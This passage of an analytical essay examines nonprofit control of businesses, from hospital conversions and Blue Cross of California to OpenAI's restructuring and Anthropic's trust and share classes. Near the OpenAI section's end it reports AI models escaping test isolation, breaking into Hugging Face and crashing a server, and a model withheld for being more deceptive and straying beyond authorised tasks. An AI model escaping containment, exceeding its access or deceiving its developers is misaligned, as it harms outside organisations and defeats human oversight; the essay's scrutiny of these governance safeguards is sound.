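| Change in home health care, 1997 to 2000, after payments fell | −37.5 points | −7.7 points | −1.5 points |

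Home health care is the most revealing of these because its profitability changed. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, paid a fixed sum for a hospital stay but reimbursed nursing at home separately, so a hospital could discharge a patient early and bill again. For-profits quickly entered the business, then quickly left when Congress cut the payments in 1997. Nonprofits moved in the same direction but much less. They also fall between the other two types in the rest of the table, so the nonprofit form seems to weaken the influence of profit without removing it.

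Nonprofit hospitals tend to offer different services where they face more for-profit competition. Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, compared nonprofit hospitals in markets where for-profits had more than 15 per cent of the business with those in markets where for-profits had less than 10 per cent. Nonprofits with more for-profit competition were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery and 5.8 points more likely to offer MRI, but 6.0 points less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care and 5.9 points less likely to offer treatment for HIV and AIDS.

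Horwitz and Nichols found that nonprofits offer fewer unprofitable services where for-profits neglect them, which suggests that nonprofits don't see their job as filling gaps in local care. They also found that for-profit competition had no significant effect on nonprofits' profit margins. Together, these findings suggest that nonprofits may want to provide as much care as they can afford, using profitable services to pay for the others.

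Suppose, with invented figures, that a nonprofit hospital makes $10 million a year on heart surgery and loses $6 million on psychiatric emergencies and $4 million on its HIV clinic, so it breaks even. Then a for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes 40 per cent of the heart patients, which cuts the surgical profit to $6 million. The nonprofit now loses $4 million a year, and it could break even again by closing the HIV clinic. That would make it more like its rival, even though its directors' goals had not changed.

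There is also evidence that nonprofits imitate for-profit competitors. In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan (2000) returned to the California subsidy and found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profits responded to it significantly more than other nonprofits did. Differences in how short of money they were did not explain this. Duggan thinks differences in their governing boards support the idea that for-profit neighbours make nonprofits more interested in profit. Horwitz cites research on upcoding, or billing for a more serious illness than the patient has. For-profits upcoded more than other hospitals, but nonprofits in heavily for-profit areas did so about as often as for-profits.

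For-profits may simply prefer places where nonprofits already behaved commercially. The pattern held when Horwitz and Nichols tried several definitions of a local market and, in some tests, classified each hospital by its market in the first year of the study. They found it again among rural hospitals in *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011). These results make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

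Competition therefore seems to make nonprofit hospitals better run and to shift their services somewhat towards profitable ones. The shift of about 6 percentage points is modest, given that nearly half of nonprofits offered psychiatric emergency care, so competition in that market weakened their mission but did not eliminate it.

### Turning a charity into a company

Some nonprofits have gone further and become for-profit companies. Among the California hospitals Duggan studied, ten did so between 1987 and 1995, while nine for-profit hospitals became nonprofits.

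Patients seem to do worse for a while after a hospital becomes for-profit. According to *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (2002), deaths rose in the first one to two years after conversion, while profits rose markedly and staff numbers fell. The decline in quality was much smaller after that, and hospitals that gave up for-profit status showed no similar decline. The proposed explanation is that new owners save money on the parts of quality that patients can't easily see, as Hansmann's theory of contract failure would predict. Lewellen and colleagues also found that quality and the share of Medicaid patients fell when nonprofits became for-profit.

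A conversion also raises the question of how much the new company or the buyer must pay for what the nonprofit has built up. The money has to stay in charitable use, so it usually goes to a foundation.

A regulator who values a nonprofit only by its accounts will usually set the price too low. For example, a nonprofit insurer might have assets that exceed its debts by $300 million and make $100 million a year. If investors would pay twelve times its annual profit, the business is worth $1.2 billion. If the regulator accepted $300 million, the new shareholders would get the other $900 million for nothing. The accounts leave out most of what buyers want, such as the brand, the customers and the contracts with doctors.

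In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, then sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public for roughly $500 million. It gave nothing to a foundation at the time, and nearly avoided ever doing so, by arguing that the nonprofit still existed and still owned the rest. But the share sale implied that the whole business was worth about $2.5 billion.

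Consumer groups objected, and state officials pressed Blue Cross for the full value. In 1996 it completed the conversion and provided more than $3 billion, in cash and WellPoint shares, for two new health foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. Paying partly in shares was a sensible way to deal with the difficulty of valuation, because a foundation that owns shares gains if the price turns out to have been too low. OpenAI's recapitalisation also raised the question of what a charity's stake is worth.

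The foundations received money but no lasting control over the insurer. The California HealthCare Foundation had to sell down its shares over the following years, and WellPoint then answered to ordinary investors. The foundations could pay for clinics, but they couldn't decide whom WellPoint insured or what it charged. This may be a fair exchange for a charity that mainly wants to pay for health care, but it is a poor one for a charity whose purpose is to make a particular business behave well, because making grants wouldn't restore its say over that business.

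For-profit systems bought many nonprofit hospitals in the 1990s, and some attorneys general began to block the deals. Many states passed laws that required advance notice or official approval for such deals. Lewellen and colleagues estimate that in states without an approval requirement, a nonprofit hospital is 1.1 percentage points less likely than a for-profit to join another system in a given year. Where a state requires approval from one authority, the gap is 3.7 points. Laws that require only notice make no detectable difference.

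These laws mainly stopped for-profit buyers, as their supporters intended. But they stopped sales of badly run hospitals as often as sales of good ones, and nonprofits in poor financial shape were more likely to close in the stricter states. The laws also protect managers from losing their jobs in a takeover. Lewellen and colleagues found that turnover among nonprofit chief executives, normally 12 per cent a year, rises by about 10 percentage points after another system takes over.

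### What could carry over to safety

Psychiatric emergency care is the hospital service most like safety work in an AI company. It loses money because the people who benefit pay little towards it, so more profitable services have to support it. Horwitz and Nichols's results suggest that a mission-led AI developer would do less safety work as for-profit rivals took its best customers, even if its directors cared about safety as much as before. The effect could well be larger than in hospitals, because most of the developer's main rivals are ordinary for-profit companies, whereas the hospital study counted a for-profit share of 15 per cent or more as heavy competition. A developer with patient investors could run at a loss for longer than a hospital can, but only while they were willing to keep funding it.

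The benefits of competition are less likely to carry over to AI. Patients and their doctors can learn something about a hospital, and researchers can count how many of its heart-attack patients die. Serious AI accidents would be rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 0.5 per cent chance. After ten years the careful developer has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has a 95 per cent chance. Customers would usually see no difference between their records, so the careful developer would gain no business from its care.

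Publishing a safety score might help, but the experience of hospitals suggests that such scores can mislead. After the American government began to penalise hospitals for readmitting too many patients, some recorded their patients as sicker than before, which made the same number of readmissions look better. For this reason, Lewellen and colleagues checked their results separately for deaths and readmissions. An AI developer that runs and reports its own safety tests would have similar opportunities to make its results look better, and outsiders would have no count of deaths to check them against.

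## What happened when a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business?

Competition from for-profit rivals pushed nonprofit hospitals a few percentage points towards profitable services. OpenAI's nonprofit has faced much heavier pressure, because the business it controls spends tens of billions of dollars a year and depends on researchers whom large technology companies want to hire. Investors have got rid of the cap on their profits. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, but nearly all of its own directors also sit on the company's board.

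### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that planned to publish its research for anyone to use for free. In the University of Auckland's *OpenAI’s evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit* (2026), the legal scholar Alexandra Andhov explains that the nonprofit form was meant to take the profit motive out of developing powerful AI, and to signal this to researchers, regulators and the public.

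Donations could not pay for the large models that OpenAI wanted to train. In early 2018 Elon Musk, a founder who had given $38 million, proposed to take control of OpenAI, either by owning most of a new for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and Musk left the board that year.

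In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI warned investors in their agreement that the mission came before profit, and only a minority of the directors could own a stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but it got no seat on the board, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

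OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. Those in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. For example, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

| Total profit the company pays out | 1 per cent of it | What the investor keeps | What passes to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
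| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap makes a difference only in the last row. Her money would have to grow by about 58 per cent a year to reach the cap within ten years. The cap therefore cost investors little unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. OpenAI's founders thought this was possible because they were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.

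The Conversation puts the cap on Microsoft's returns at 100 times its initial investment, or $100 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, and had good reason to, since a cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion would have been $1.3 trillion, which few companies have ever been worth.

The nonprofit shrank as the work moved to the subsidiary. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By 2024 its main asset was its control of a business, and donations had almost stopped, at $4,433 for the year. This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which donors give less as an organisation finds other income.

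### How a board lost a fight it had the legal right to win

On 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the power to do this without anyone else's consent. Within a week he was chief executive again, and three of the four had left the board.

Nobody who opposed the directors could legally overrule them.

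| Who | Formal power over the decision | What they could do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | A seat on the board, until his dismissal | Lead the staff elsewhere |
| Employees | None | Resign together, as nearly all of them threatened to |
| Microsoft | None | Hire them all and give them computing power |
| Other investors | None | Hold back new money, including a planned purchase of employees' shares |

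Microsoft's role was probably decisive. A mass resignation is normally hard to organise, because each person has to find a new job and may lose valuable shares. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. It already had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the researchers could have continued much the same work there.

Weiss argues that only a steward who would let the company die can resist this kind of pressure. But a board can use the threat of closing a company only if closing it would stop the dangerous work, which might not have happened at OpenAI. If the directors had stood firm, OpenAI might have lost nearly all its staff, but the research would have continued inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any say.

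The directors also handled the dismissal badly and never gave the staff a detailed account of their reasons. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a New Yorker profile of Altman which reports that the director Ilya Sutskever had collected seventy pages of internal messages to make the case against him. Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent them as disappearing messages, yet he later signed the employees' letter. Meanwhile, Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls.

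A better-prepared board might have won over the staff, or at least persuaded Microsoft to stay neutral. It's hard to tell how much of the defeat was due to the board's mistakes and how much to the structure. But the structure gave the directors only the right to dismiss Altman, and to make the dismissal last they also needed enough of the staff to stay.

### Money that would turn into debt

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors. According to The Conversation, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, in which investors could own shares without any cap on profits.

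A restructuring would give an investor who had put in $100 million ordinary shares with unlimited gains. Without one, she would have a lender's claim to repayment, which ranks ahead of owners' claims when a company runs short of money. OpenAI could not have repaid her from its own income. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) gives its net margin for 2024 as −134 per cent, a loss of $1.34 for each dollar of revenue. On revenue of $3.7 billion, that is a loss of about $5 billion. OpenAI would have needed new investors to repay the old ones, and the new investors would have asked why the old ones were leaving.

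Investors who could not vote had therefore gained strong influence over the structure. The nonprofit's directors could still refuse to change it, just as they could have refused to take Altman back, but refusing would have been ruinous. Andhov and Murray describe this as the general pattern of OpenAI's history. At each stage the company put safeguards in place, and then a small group of funders, its commercial partners and the need for capital put pressure on those safeguards.

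### The first plan and its reversal

OpenAI first planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and end the nonprofit's control of it. The nonprofit would have had shares and a budget for good causes. The two foundations created from Blue Cross of California ended up in a similar position, with a lot of money and no say over the insurer.

Critics disagreed about what should happen instead. The *Not for Private Gain* letter called for the nonprofit to keep control. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian civic groups, wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. LAist reports that the coalition cited Blue Cross as the precedent.

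The decision depended on two attorneys general. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. Rob Bonta of California also investigated, since OpenAI is based there. On 5 May 2025, after both had pressed it, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying fully with the law and would continue to.

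OpenAI was an unusually famous case, and a smaller AI nonprofit that wanted to convert might get much less scrutiny from the few officials who oversee nonprofits.

Investors kept funding OpenAI after the reversal. Two months after OpenAI completed the revised plan, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment. Investors had wanted shares without a cap on returns, and they could get them while the nonprofit kept control.

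### What the October 2025 agreement contains

OpenAI now consists of the OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit under a new name, and OpenAI Group, a PBC that runs the business. Bonta's office and OpenAI set out the terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings accepted very similar terms the next day.

The Foundation's control is separate from its financial stake. It owns about 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 per cent, and employees and other investors own the rest. Its control comes from Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, two members of EyesOnOpenAI, want investors to know before they buy that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the board (*We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026).

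| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation's board |
| Requiring safety measures or halting a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Changing the company's mission, selling the company, or creating most kinds of new share with a vote on directors | The company, with the Foundation's written consent |
| Giving up the Class N shares | The Foundation's board |
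| Prices, products, pay and other ordinary business | The company's directors |

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing that PBC law requires. The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and a contract gives it a right of approval over the company's safety decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same papers as its directors.

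Whether the directors can consider revenue depends on what counts as safety. Suppose staff propose a change that keeps teenagers talking to ChatGPT for longer. If this is a safety question, the directors have to ignore the extra revenue, but if it is a product question, they can weigh the revenue against the public benefit, and the revenue will probably affect their decision. The memorandum does not define safety, and OpenAI has not published the contract.

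The Foundation's board can also weaken the arrangement. It can narrow the committee's authority if it tells the attorney general beforehand, and it can give up the Foundation's Class N shares. The Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors, but the memorandum doesn't use that word for the power to remove them. It is therefore unclear whether other shareholders could also dismiss a director, though only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

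California has kept some means of enforcing the terms. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. The office can then hire experts at the Foundation's expense, which partly solves the problem of understaffed regulators. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

### Was the Foundation paid enough for the cap?

The recapitalisation ended the caps. Whether the Foundation lost money depends on how much the caps would have let investors take in total. Suppose that investors would have received everything up to an amount *C*, and the nonprofit everything above it. If the company eventually pays out a total of *V*, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C* under the caps, and receives 0.26*V* now. Its stake is worth more than the old arrangement whenever *V* is below *C*/0.74.

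The table assumes that *V* is $1.25 trillion, the valuation that OpenAI was seeking from investors late in 2026.

| Total allowed to investors under the caps | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $750 billion | $325 billion |
| $1 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | Nothing | $325 billion |

The caps would have been better for the nonprofit if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and that was the case they were designed for.

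Aguilar and Bracy complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. However, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Moelis as an independent adviser that helped analyse the deal. Fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of the review's three stated aims, but the announcement gives no valuation, so outsiders still can't check the price.

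The Foundation became much richer in 2025. It began the year with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion of shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025 and in March 2026 promised at least $1 billion over the following year. One billion dollars is 0.6 per cent of its assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent a year, but the rule doesn't apply to the Foundation because it is not a private foundation.

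### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit. He asked for up to $134 billion and for the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's gifts had created no charitable trust, that he had no right to enforce one even if they had, and that he had brought some of his claims too late.

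After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find for OpenAI. The nine jurors did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). They found that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, and the jury decided that any harm to him had happened before those dates. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict.

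The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The verdict reveals a difficulty with relying on donors to enforce a nonprofit's promises. OpenAI changed in steps over many years, and by the time its direction was clear, the early steps were too old for a donor to challenge. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* draws a similar lesson about relying on private individuals. Musk's motives were also open to question, since he owns a rival AI company, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had once wanted a for-profit OpenAI under his own control.

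Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court had not ruled on the verdict by early December 2026. The appeal will probably depend on when Musk should have realised what was happening, so a win would most likely give him only another chance to argue the main question. A separate appeal, which reached the same court by July, concerns xAI's accusation that OpenAI stole trade secrets.

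### The first year under the agreement

Two groups of critics have checked OpenAI's conduct against the agreement. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the open letter, published a point-by-point audit in September. The harsher *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) came out around the agreement's first anniversary. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI most likely wrote it, judging by two details. The report card refers to its writers' own letter to Bonta in May 2026, and it objects to a contract with the chip maker Cerebras that the coalition asked Bonta to investigate, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

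Both groups object to the overlapping boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. In Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish study, companies did best when the overlap was at most 25 per cent, and at OpenAI it is 82 per cent. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website.

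Some directors have also invested in OpenAI's suppliers. The *Report Card* puts OpenAI's contract with Cerebras at $20 billion and names Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as Cerebras shareholders. The 2019 limit on directors' stakes covered stakes in OpenAI itself, and that kind of rule does not apply to directors who profit from what OpenAI buys.

The critics' complaint about the mission statement is weaker. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The next filing dropped both "safely" and the clause about financial return. But a tax form only summarises a mission and doesn't bind anyone. The binding text is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the agreement preserved, and Not For Private Gain itself found no change to the mission since the restructuring.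 Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring* reports OpenAI's reply that its goal has stayed the same. Dropping the clause about financial return seems more telling than dropping "safely", though it is also more honest, because OpenAI now has shareholders who expect a return.

The most serious evidence against the new structure is an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's audit, roughly 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but decided they did not need to stop them. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the tests resumed. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind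 the break-in.

Not For Private Gain describes this as a possible breach of the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. But the rule is about motives, and the company may just have been careless. Anthropic and Meta also failed to isolate models properly, and those models got into other organisations' systems. The incident is better evidence of thin oversight than of a breach. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings, and the Foundation has no visible staff to help its part-time members find out about them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation.

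There is also evidence that the safeguards have some effect. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the American government.

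The agreement required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. It could have chosen someone much less critical. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he believes that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano and Kolter can easily be outvoted on the full board, but they have more influence on the committee, which can stop a release.

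Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

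This is hard to reconcile with Lévesque's view that leading AI companies resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of money. It is less clear that the nonprofit deserves the credit. The company's safety chief gave the public explanation, and an ordinary company might also have held back a deceptive model if its agents had hacked somebody two months earlier and California was investigating. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case for crediting the nonprofit would be stronger if the committee had blocked a model that the company's managers wanted to release. That may have happened in the two delays Kolter mentioned, but OpenAI has not published the details.

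### Does the mission need this much money?

OpenAI defends the restructuring by saying it could not pursue the mission without capital. Its lawyers told the jury that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). OpenAI's spending supports this argument, since the company is on course to use up about $45 billion in cash in 2026, and at that rate the nonprofit's whole 2018 budget would last about ten hours. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, also makes a charitable argument, that the recapitalisation gave the Foundation access to significant resources.

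The argument assumes that OpenAI has to build AGI itself. Not For Private Gain replies that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. In its charter, which it agreed to keep publishing, OpenAI promises that if another careful project comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. A small nonprofit could pursue the mission through research, standards and advice.

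OpenAI could argue, much as McDonnell and Rozenshtein do, that a laboratory without leading models has little influence over the companies that have them. This is reasonable, but rivals will always be spending more, so the need to keep up can justify almost any concession to investors. In 2019 OpenAI offered them returns of up to 100 times their money, and in 2025 it removed the cap.

### Plans to sell shares to the public

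OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November Brockman also expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by 1 December OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027, and had cut the amount it hoped to raise privately from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected. The company has not set a date for the listing.

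New shareholders should not be able to take over the board if the Class N shares remain unchanged after the listing, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that they will. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has kept control of a listed company in a similar way for decades. A share price could help the OpenAI Foundation's directors judge the company's management, but not the safety of its models.

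The prospect of a listing is already affecting how OpenAI works. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), drawing on American press reports, describes a memo that Brockman sent employees on 3 December. He told them that a public company's business figures would be scrutinised more closely, and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. Managers asked staff to prioritise projects that would soon bring in revenue over gaining users. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was about 20 per cent below its internal target for the quarter.

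## Can a trust keep Anthropic to its mission on the stock market?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI's and about five years after seven former OpenAI employees founded the company. The founders made it a company that investors could own, with no nonprofit above it, and later gave an outside trust the right to choose most of its directors. Public shareholders can't outvote the trust, but it is much less certain that the trust could overrule the founders.

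### Trustees with no money at stake

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Its founders thought this was insufficient because, as Anthropic's 2023 announcement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, a PBC's directors may consider the public's interests but answer only to stockholders.

The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, so those directors answer to it rather than to ordinary shareholders. It is a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than named people, and it has five trustees. They hold one special share, called Class T, which lets them elect directors but brings in no money. A trustee therefore loses no money by delaying a profitable product.

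Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, much as the board of a nonprofit hospital does. Before choosing, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust.

In October 2026 the only founding trustee still serving was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had welcomed for his background in law and international affairs, was no longer a trustee. Stubbs joined on 21 October, according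 to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Two of the five seats were empty until then, and one was still empty when Anthropic published its plans for the listing five days later.

Anthropic had promised trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among the first trustees, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. Stubbs probably comes closest, since he has written about AI models giving different answers to the same question. Weiss thinks this gap in knowledge will weaken outside stewards. The trustees can partly make up for it by choosing directors who know more than they do.

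The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though it may refuse to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. If the trustees neglect their duties, the company can sue them, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but the public cannot. The trustees are therefore more likely to face a lawsuit for being too cautious than for being too lax.

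### How the trust got its majority

The trust's power grew in steps. Anthropic's first investment agreements, in 2021, provided for a committee that would elect its first director in 2023, and Anthropic used the two years to turn the committee into a trust. At first the trust could choose one of the company's five directors, then two and then three as time passed and the company raised more money. In any case it was to choose a majority within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that the public has more at stake as the company grows.

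Before the listing, the trust's main weakness was that investors could abolish it. Most changes to the trust needed the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without their consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this provision a "failsafe" and said it was needed because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong.

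*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the listing, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, such as how much of the stock it would take to end the trust. If two-thirds had been enough, a few large investors might have been able to end it, and the trustees would have had good reason not to upset them. If it had taken 95 per cent, any three founders with 2 per cent each could have blocked the vote.

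According to a Harvard paper described by Fortune (2026), the same provision is a strength. The paper argues that OpenAI's directors hurt both investors and their own mission when they dismissed Altman, since he is still there and the directors who cared about safety are gone. It argues that Anthropic's design is better because a supermajority of investors can remove trustees who do this kind of damage. But investors can't easily tell a reckless trustee from a brave one during a dispute, and both would cost them money.

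### Five classes of share

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. A company files this document with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. NDTV Profit describes the five classes of share in the statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
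| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | None |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders will win any general vote they agree on. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1 per cent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding at between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some stock options. Together the founders own roughly a tenth of the company.

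At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion. These holdings give the people who run Anthropic a strong reason not to waste its money, a reason that the directors of a typical foundation lack. They also have a reason to want a high share price, even for the shares they have pledged, because a higher price means more money for the causes they support. Anthropic itself has promised at least 5 per cent of its stock, worth about $55 billion at the offer price, to a "public benefit" fund.

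The founders' extra votes will eventually end. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for serious cause. The Class F share starts to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

KSL reports that Anthropic's board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Shareholders will be able to replace only about a third of the board in any year, so a hostile buyer would need at least two elections to win control. Large American companies have mostly given up this defence because it makes boards less responsive to shareholders. At Anthropic it would matter mainly if the trust also lost its share of the board, since the trust's directors could otherwise outvote the hostile buyer's.

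The 50.1 per cent vote may also have changed who can use the failsafe. If the failsafe survives and Anthropic counts votes for it as it does on general matters, outside investors can no longer reach a supermajority without the founders. That protects the trust against investors acting alone, but founders in a dispute with the trustees could still use the failsafe if they won over enough investors.

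### The seventh director

Most press accounts say that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News includes an important qualification about one of the four.

| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Holders of Class A and Class F shares, which in practice means the founders |
| One | The trust nominates a candidate, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal |

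The founders will probably control the nominating committee, which limits the trust's power over the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, is a member. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to keep this committee independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder can elect most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that power, so a founder can sit on the committee.

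If Anthropic's managers want to launch a new model that the trustees believe is too dangerous, the trustees have several ways to respond.

| What the trustees can do | What could stop them |
|---|---|
| Ask for the results of safety tests | Anthropic may withhold some information |
| Advise the managers and the board against the launch | Neither has to follow the advice |
| Replace the three directors whom they alone elect | No other shareholder has a vote, but they need time to find new directors |
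| Replace the seventh director | The nominating committee can refuse |
| Halt the launch or dismiss the chief executive | Only the board can do this, and it takes four votes if all seven directors vote |

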